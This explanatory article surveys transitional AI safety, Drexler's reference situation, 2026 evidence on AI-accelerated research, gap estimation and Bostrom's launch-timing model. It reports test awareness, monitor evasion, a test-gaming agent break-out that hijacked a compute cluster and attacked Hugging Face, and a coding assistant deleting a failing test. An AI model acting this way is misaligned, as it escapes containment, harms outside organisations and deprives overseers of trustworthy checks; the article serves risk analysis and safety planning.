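# Transitional AI safety: managing risk while AI capability runs ahead of safety solutions

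## The situation transitional AI safety is meant for

Transitional AI safety is the set of measures that lower the risk from artificial intelligence until researchers understand full solutions and have them ready to use. It is meant for a period when AI systems are already very powerful and widely used, but nobody knows how to make an AI agent with far more than human ability safe. The measures include slowing the development of new systems, restricting what a system can learn or remember, and limiting access to dangerous abilities to vetted users.

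The engineer Eric Drexler named and first described the problem in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University. He wrote it after giving a talk there in December 2014. He started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence* examined what could go wrong once AI agents are far more capable than people, and suggested that adequate safety solutions might take a long time to find. Drexler considered the case in which such AI is developed before those solutions are found.

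The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) had noticed a similar lag in less advanced autonomous systems, where safety research was improving but still trailed work on capability. It quoted engineers who thought full testing was becoming impossible, because the number of possible states and inputs grows as the systems become more complex.

### Drexler's four conditions

Drexler's reference situation has four parts:

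1. AI technology has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended recursive improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no fixed end point.
2. The content and workings of the emerging superintelligent systems are effectively opaque to the people who run them.
3. Continuing pressure to apply AI ensures that people will exploit superintelligence widely.
4. No fully adequate solution to the problems of superintelligent agency is ready.

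He called this the difficult case. Measures that help under these conditions should also help under easier ones.

Drexler used "superintelligence" to mean a superhuman ability to learn, together with the superhuman skills that result. An infant lacks adult skills, yet people call it intelligent because it can learn. Similarly, a superintelligent system might know a great deal of mathematics and nothing about politics or language. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities. Under that definition, a narrow superintelligence is a contradiction. Drexler needed the looser definition because he hoped to use a superhuman ability to learn without building a superintelligent agent.

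The expectation of wide use shapes Drexler's response most. He pointed to the momentum of competitive research and to its rewards, including profit, scientific knowledge, health and perhaps real security. He thought it unwise to assume that people would leave such a technology alone, and concluded that researchers should look for low-risk ways to apply it. Anyone who believes governments can prevent its use altogether will reject this condition and see less need for interim measures other than a halt.

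### Self-improvement, agency and alignment

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems improve the next AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose a model rewrites its developer's training program, the new program produces a better model in half the time, and that model rewrites the program again. The self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that this is concerning because each stronger model arrives sooner than the last, so people have less time to verify that it is safe before it helps build its successor.

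Strong agency is an AI system's ability and tendency to form long-range goals and plans and act on them in the world. An ordinary chess program picks a move and stops. But Drexler recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a machine attempting to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers. A machine that planned this and acted on the plan would have strong agency, even though its original goal didn't look dangerous. Drexler sketched a risky path in which a superintelligent system gains broad knowledge of the world, develops explicit long-range goals, plans action on a global scale and finds effective means to carry out its plans. He preferred a path in which a system works on a given problem with the computing resources its operators assign, delivers an answer and stops.

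Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass and the assistant deletes the test, it has followed the request literally but missed its purpose. A misaligned system without strong agency mostly spoils the task it was given, but one with strong agency could pursue the wrong goal for a long time and resist correction. Drexler's interim measures aim to delay this combination of misalignment and strong agency.

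### What an interim measure can achieve

Drexler expected three benefits from transitional measures:

- They can extend the time available for studying the long-term control of AI.
- They can let researchers experiment with working AI technology, which may surprise them.
- They may allow people to apply superintelligent problem-solving to the problem of managing superintelligence, which he considered perhaps the most important motivation for the whole line of research.

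These benefits do not all favour the same policy. A long delay gives the most time for study, which is valuable even if the most powerful systems stay switched off. But practical experience and AI assistance both require somebody to build and run the systems. Relying on AI assistance is also somewhat circular, because the assistant is built with the same opaque technology whose safety is in doubt. Its answers are most useful where people can check them without trusting the system, as with a mathematical proof.

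A full solution would make superintelligent agents safe for as long as anyone operates them. An interim measure can be useful while falling well short of that standard. Suppose a company cuts a model off from the internet, and the barrier holds for a year before a more capable model finds a way around it. The barrier has failed as a permanent safeguard, but it has succeeded as an interim measure if people used the year well, to do research and gain experience with the model, and noticed the breach in time. If nobody notices the breach, the barrier may have done harm, because developers who trusted it may have built faster than they would otherwise have dared.

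Drexler's proposals centre on limiting what an AI system knows and retains. He wrote that the techniques in themselves "cannot ensure safety", because people could combine safe, narrow systems into a broad and dangerous one. When FHI announced the report, it also described the range of safe applications as an open question.

### How far late 2026 resembles the reference situation

**Recursive improvement.** AI had not achieved full recursive self-improvement by the end of November 2026. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states, "We are not there yet". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same in an essay on 30 November but thought that AI might get there soon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026),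 an unfriendly account of the essay.

AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, while people still chose which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also found that human researchers remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for a doubling of progress through AI. The company based that on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

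Sceptics doubt that this amounts to the beginning of Drexler's situation. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, noted that systems that improve through feedback have existed for decades. He considers it far harder to build an AI that conducts research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a writer who works at OpenAI raises a different objection. He agrees that handing AI companies over to AI would be a bad idea, but fears that alarm about it is leading to policies against the long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI.

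Both objections count against the claim that the full loop has begun. They are weaker evidence that interim measures can wait, because a partial loop already shortens the time people have to examine one model before the next arrives. Anthropic thought the most likely near future was one in which AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. That condition is milder than Drexler's, and it leaves people with decisions they can still make slowly.

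**Opacity.** The match is closer here. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes similar findings from the system card, or safety document, that OpenAI released with its new model in November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

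In 2015, Drexler assumed systems whose contents people could not read. Current models, however, write out much of their reasoning in words. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could for now still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects that advantage to disappear in the cases where it matters most.

**Pressure to use the systems.** OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after scrapping an earlier update over concerns about how reliably the model stayed within its authorised scope. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while the two companies were competing heatedly for business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) noted that investors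 bid Anthropic's shares 17% above the offer price on the first day, even though the company's founders had warned of catastrophe. The US administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

AI companies have shown some voluntary restraint despite the pressure, on a scale of weeks. OpenAI briefly paused the training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability reached so far) by at least six weeks, and held back general release of new frontier models while it improved its detection of misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI that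 people exploit so widely is also still short of superintelligence.

As in Drexler's case, there is no full solution, though the immediate danger is smaller. Anthropic said it was least certain about what would happen to alignment under full recursive self-improvement. Models might discover solutions that people have not, or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Anthropic gave a more reassuring assessment of the systems it had in the summer of 2026, but that assessment does not provide a way to build a safe superintelligent agent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review, supported part of the assessment, agreeing that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low.

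### Which comes first, self-improvement or strong agency

Drexler's plan assumes that the capacity for recursive improvement will appear before the risks of strong agency. Developers could then study and redirect the improving systems in what he called a "non-adversarial context", meaning that nothing in the system would be working against them. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of a system at successive stages, and record the steps between them. If a system begins to develop in a worrying direction, they can go back to an earlier copy and take another route.

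Events in 2026 gave some reason to doubt the assumption. OpenAI judged its first Astra model to have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms. None of this amounts to strong agency in Drexler's sense, because carrying out a long task unaided is different from forming one's own long-range goals. But models' ability to act has advanced considerably, while full self-improvement has not been demonstrated.

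Drexler wanted to use the AI itself to build simpler and safer successors, but if strong agency comes first, the AI could shape those successors to suit its own goals. Going back to an earlier version also requires knowing which checkpoint was harmless, and a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them may look the same before and after it becomes harmful. A system able to break into well-defended computers could also copy itself elsewhere before anyone decides to restore the old version.

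Drexler had a fallback in case the order went wrong on the main path. Developers could still establish the right order by returning to an early, unproblematic checkpoint and redeveloping the capacity for self-improvement under control. They would need to have kept such a checkpoint and to spend months repeating old work while their rivals carried on. That is hard to count on if competitive pressure is as relentless as Drexler himself expected. The fallback is more credible if several developers slow down together or if one has a comfortable lead.

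Developers and governments have to judge how far safeguards lag behind capability, decide how much delay is worth the drawbacks, and find ways to slow development, first within one company or country and then among rivals. During the delay, they need to get useful work from powerful systems at lower risk, give defenders a head start with dangerous capabilities, and use the time for safety research. Eventually, someone has to decide when it is safe to proceed with development.

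## Judging how far safety lags behind capability

The preparedness gap is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the availability of adequate safeguards against it. A planner can estimate it in four steps:

1. Choose one dangerous capability and forecast when an AI system will first have it.
2. Estimate when adequate safeguards against it will be ready to use.
3. Subtract the arrival date from the date of the safeguards. A negative result means that the safeguards come first.
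4. Correct both dates for the help that AI gives to capability research and to safety research.

Each capability needs its own estimate of the safety lag, because the same model could leave a gap of weeks in one field and years in another. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, point out that in cybersecurity defenders can use a new model to find and patch weaknesses before attackers get hold of it. Engineered viruses are harder to prepare for, because protective equipment and safeguards against misuse may take too long to develop and distribute.

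### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A company expects that, at the present pace of research, its models will be able to carry out a damaging cyberattack unaided in 24 months. It thinks it needs 36 months to build monitoring and containment good enough to stop such a model, so safety would lag capability by 12 months.

If AI then multiplies the pace of capability research by *c* and the pace of safety research by *s*, the gap becomes 36/*s* − 24/*c* months.

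| Invented case | Capability arrives | Safeguards ready | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up neither | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| AI doubles the pace of both | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| AI doubles the pace of capability research but makes safety research only 1.2 times as fast | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |
| AI doubles the pace of both, but 12 months of the safety work cannot go faster | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |

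With capability research at double speed, safety research would have to run three times as fast to close the gap. Even the six-month gap is more serious than it looks, because capability now advances as far in six months as it used to in twelve.

The last row allows for safety work that AI can't speed up, such as passing a law or getting thousands of organisations to install a patch. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive project. Patching then replaced discovery as the slow step.

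The single numbers also leave out a lot of uncertainty. If the capability could arrive between months 12 and 36, and the safeguards between months 24 and 60, the safeguards could arrive anywhere from 12 months before the capability to 48 months after it.

AI may help capability research more than safety research, because models do best at tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, and capability researchers usually have a benchmark score to aim at. Some safety problems have a score too, but a central question in safety is how a model would behave in situations nobody has tested, and researchers have no known answers to check against. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned that in an especially bad case, AI might accelerate capability research just as dangerous new abilities were emerging and alignment techniques that had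 worked until then were failing.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

Forecasters have relied heavily on METR's time horizons to estimate the capability date. METR times skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called this measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

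The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Forecasts from this series depend heavily on the assumed rate of growth. Fist and Khan use a doubling time of seven months, whereas Anthropic puts the recent figure at about four. If task length starts at 16 hours and doubles every seven months, after two years it reaches about a month of full-time work for a person. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about half a year.

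The measure has now reached the limit of its current tasks. METR can find the task length at which a model fails half the time only if its collection contains enough tasks that the model fails. Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, which METR placed at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks are slow to add because timing each one may take a skilled person days or weeks. The series therefore can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down beyond 16 hours.

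### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates this kind of data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share doesn't measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, the company may not move much faster.

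METR's November investigation examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and held about 15 staff interviews. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

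METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

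Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported some disagreement within METR's team. The estimate is still the best outside evidence on the subject, but relying on it means trusting METR's judgement.

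Staff surveys give much larger estimates but deserve less weight. In March, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

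Code output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July, METR (2026) worked out two situations that could produce this increase, and the figure alone isn't enough to distinguish between them. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, while additional code was worth little because researchers had to spend their time on other bottlenecks. Or AI may have made coding only moderately faster, while additional code was valuable enough that researchers chose to write much more of it.

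Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they can miss some of the developers and tasks that gain most from AI. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported in February that, in a later trial, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true benefit could be much higher, because the trial was missing some of the developers and tasks that benefit most.

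### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group has repeatedly moved its dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update in the summer shortened the timelines only slightly.

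The November update was more dramatic. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the group's new view that a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research, will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. The forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given a median of about 2030 for the superhuman researcher. If the expected date of the safeguards did not change, his revision alone would widen the gap by about three years.

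METR's report on Anthropic influenced this update more than anything else. The new forecast therefore isn't independent confirmation of METR's finding, and any error in that finding would carry over into it. Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI, thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is less likely than not. The quick revision also suggests that forecasters don't understand the process well, since Kokotajlo had given roughly a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported.

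### Evidence on the safety side

In July 2026, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated during a cybersecurity test. Fist and Khan describe how the agents worked out how to exchange messages, pooled the software weaknesses each had found, escaped their test environment and took control of an OpenAI computing cluster. From there they attacked outside organisations.

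METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. An ordinary test objective was enough to cause the break-in, without any plan to seize power.

The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Models could therefore break out before there was containment that could stop them or monitoring that could quickly identify the source of an attack. OpenAI later paused some of its training. The incident is weaker evidence about models in ordinary public use, which work under different conditions, but AI companies run their newest and least understood models in tests of this kind.

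Other safeguards may weaken as models improve. OpenAI reported test awareness and monitor evasion for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both make the safeguard date harder to estimate, because a better safety result may only mean that the model recognized the test or evaded the monitor.

### Why safety progress has no agreed unit

Capability researchers can measure progress in many units, including task length and benchmark scores, but safety researchers have nothing comparable. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, in late November OpenAI published how much its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time, and proposed using this improvement to measure the pace of development.

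Safety is hard to judge partly because it depends on rare failures. A model that does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks, on average, has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without a disaster. A safety researcher therefore learns little from one task that goes well, whereas a capability researcher can learn a great deal from one success at a hard task.

A safeguard's value also depends on the model it has to contain. A monitor that catches nearly all sabotage by this year's model may miss most sabotage by next year's, so safety can get worse even if the safeguard stays the same. METR has been trying to measure this relationship for monitoring, and its *Progress Report* (2025) set the aim of finding scaling laws that describe how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes. Success would provide a unit of measurement for one kind of safeguard, but it would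 not settle how much monitoring is enough.

### The safety tax

Because there is no unit for measuring this lag, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches the long-term effects of AI, measures effort instead. He builds on the idea of a safety tax, also called an alignment tax, which *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned. The AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between persuading developers to pay this tax and doing research that reduces it.

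In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt asks how much safety a technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems have a lasting solution. Once engineers had invented error-correcting codes, they could keep using them on noisy signals with little further effort. In computer security, by contrast, every advance in the underlying technology creates new openings for attack, so defenders have to keep working. Many real problems lie in between and need a large effort at first, then a smaller one indefinitely.

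He measures both capability and safety by the work needed to reach them, in dollars or researcher-months. If a developer has put 1,000 researcher-months into capability and needs 100 for safety, the required tax is 10%. Plotting this percentage against capability gives a curve that typically climbs to a peak and then settles at a lower long-run level. A world that can agree to a 10% tax is safe wherever the curve stays below 10%. If the curve peaks at 40%, the same world will be in danger while the curve is above 10%, even if 10% would be more than enough later.

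Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak for AI probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He also considers AI an unusually changeable case, because particular advances in AI can alter the trade-off between capability and safety. A peak could form at that level because people can catch and undo most of the mistakes of weaker systems, and far more capable systems may arrive only after AI has done much of the necessary safety research. In between, a system could be strong enough to defeat existing safeguards before anyone has good reason to trust it to design new ones.

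If he is right, the most dangerous gap is temporary, and a delay is most valuable shortly before and during the peak. But the analysis does not give the curve's height. Cotton-Barratt replaces the single line with a set of contours, each showing the investment needed to stay within a given level of risk. The contours lie close together for a well-understood problem, but they may be far apart for AI because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Counting researcher-months also does not show whether the researchers are working on the right thing.

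### The case that no dangerous gap exists

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology. This would give safeguards time to develop as use grows. The argument is persuasive for harms that require wide adoption, but less reassuring about AI companies, which adopt their own models first. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, for example, did not depend on wide adoption.

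Other sceptics doubt the measurements. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* describes a wide gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness. Models could handle some tasks that take people hours while failing at others that take less than ten minutes. They might also be improving more slowly on messy everyday tasks than on METR's software tasks. If so, a forecast based on time horizons would predict dangerous capabilities too early, at least where using them requires a long chain of messy steps.

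Data on publicly available models give the sceptics some support. Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that models trained to reason step by step were improving about two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. METR's result depends partly on internal models that the public index couldn't include. Mowshowitz concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of improvement.

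Sceptics could also cite Anthropic's earlier finding that its pace had not doubled in a sustained way, but that finding offers little support now that the company has declared a doubling in its November filing. METR also compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

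The bottleneck argument is stronger, because its proponents can accept the recent acceleration and still deny that it will continue. Davidson reported that many economists expect something other than thinking to hold research back. In an extreme version of their view, even unlimited intellectual labour would make progress only two or three times as fast. He thought the best objection was that research needs large computational experiments, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the results.

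Davidson used a toy example to explain when diminishing returns would stop an acceleration. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the discoveries let the company run two copies of it on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the previous one. Data on image-recognition algorithms just met this condition, but he called the evidence noisy and possibly irrelevant to advanced AI.

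METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as new information arrived, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Anthropic has described a future in which the trend flattens because energy or chips run short, or because larger models don't develop good research judgement. It thought this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measured had levelled off yet.

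### Observations that would tell the views apart

Public indexes can test METR's estimate fairly soon. The internal models behind it finished training between July and October 2026. If their capabilities reach the public in 2027 and Epoch AI's index continues at its old slope, the doubling METR estimated was probably specific to Anthropic's tests or to a slow baseline. A steeper slope would be strong evidence that the trend has changed.

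Better trials could show whether AI helps as much as its users believe. They would need to include the developers and tasks that dropped out of METR's experiment, as well as research whose answers are hard to check. Large gains in these trials would weaken the argument that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Companies could also record how much effort and computing power each improvement takes. If the effort more than doubles with every doubling of efficiency, the acceleration should fade.

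To measure safety, companies could plant examples of sabotage and record what share their monitors catch with each new model. They could also publish how long they take to notice a real breach and trace it to its source. A steady catch rate and shorter delays over several model generations would be good evidence that safeguards are keeping up. If the catch rate falls as models become more capable, the gap is growing, regardless of when full self-improvement arrives.

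## Deciding how much delay is worth its cost

Delaying more powerful AI lowers the chance of catastrophe only as fast as safety improves during the delay. It also postpones the AI's benefits, which may include saving lives. Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, so if superintelligence could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about six million deaths that it could have prevented.

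Waiting also carries risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how an AI company should pace its development, distinguishes the risk of moving to a more capable system from the risk posed by the systems the company already has. A pause stops only the first, so if the research done during it achieves nothing, waiting just adds risk. An extra month is worth taking when that month's research reduces the risk of later development by more than the waiting adds.

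Longer pauses also bring diminishing returns. If research removes about 5% of the remaining hazard each month, then under the formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause removes as much hazard as about nine months at the initial rate, and a 36-month pause only as much as about 17.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* was Drexler's starting point, counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He asks which launch date for superintelligence would give these people the most years of life on average. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may allow a better surgeon to operate, but the patient could die first.

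He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years, and that if it goes badly, everyone will die at once. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. The limit is this high because success would add so many years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

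The main model lets people choose when to launch. It uses four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe if people launch today.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105.

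After *t* years, the risk has fallen to *p*₀e⁻ʳᵗ. Life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk reaches this threshold:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The best waiting time is therefore (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)], or zero if the risk is already below the threshold.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it takes 9.4 years to reach the threshold of 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and a launch would have had about a four-in-five chance of success, so waiting would deprive about 2% of the population of long lives. After that, the deaths outweigh the extra safety. If the risk starts at 20%, it reaches the same threshold in eight months.

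If the risk halves every year, the threshold drops to 3.4%, because each extra year of delay reduces the risk by much more. Someone starting from a 20% risk should wait 2.6 years, or 3.9 years if starting from 50%. The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
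| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety research moves very fast, because the work is soon done. It is usually also short when research moves very slowly, because waiting gains little. The longest delays are worthwhile when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress.

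The threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, so people who repeat the calculation a year later will get the same launch date, provided safety has improved as they expected. But the threshold can be alarmingly high. Launching at 18.6% means accepting a nearly one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The threshold is this high because success in the model multiplies life expectancy by 35.

The model's most important input is how quickly research lowers the risk, which nobody can measure. For a planner who believes the starting risk is 50%, the best choice under the model is to launch at once if research lowers that risk by 1% a year, but to wait more than nine years if research lowers it by 10% a year.

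### How the answer shifts

Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes the distant centuries after a successful launch much less valuable. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay grows from zero to 29 years.

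Other reasonable assumptions change the best delay again. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero in both cases. Adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 1.1 years in the first case and 4.4 years in the second. But if the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under all these assumptions. The model's results are therefore stable only if safety improves quickly, and nobody has shown that it does.

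A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, launching superintelligence 50 years from now might make sense, because most of them could still expect to be alive for it. If near-superintelligent AI instead made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, the best delay would be shorter.

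The best date also varies from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has more to gain from an early launch than someone who is young and comfortable. Bostrom concludes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should generally favour an earlier date.

Including future generations would change the answer most, but Bostrom's model leaves them out. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, whereas a delay would harm them little. Bostrom acknowledges that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction, as he argued in 2003.

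*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risks of launching superintelligence and of going without it for humanity as a whole. Going without it is risky because superintelligence might protect people from other threats to their survival. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay reduces the risk of launching by more than the chance that something else ends humanity that year.

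Suppose the risk from other dangers is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Under Binder's rule, humanity would then wait about 29 years and launch when the AI risk is just under 1%. For the same AI risk, Bostrom's main model gives a wait of eight months. If the risk from other dangers is 1% a year, perhaps because the waiting period is unstable, the wait under Binder's rule shrinks to about eight years. Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept even more.

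In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of ethics worth examining, not the whole of it. Another reader defended the view as close to how most people think, since they care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. But caring mainly about the living still leaves some concern for those who come later, and even a modest amount of it would justify a lower risk at launch than Bostrom's main tables allow.

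### Spending a limited delay early or late

The calculation so far assumes that safety improves at a constant rate, which Bostrom doubts. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Once it has been built, but before its release, they can test the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects this to produce a brief "safety windfall", followed by slower progress once the easier problems are solved.

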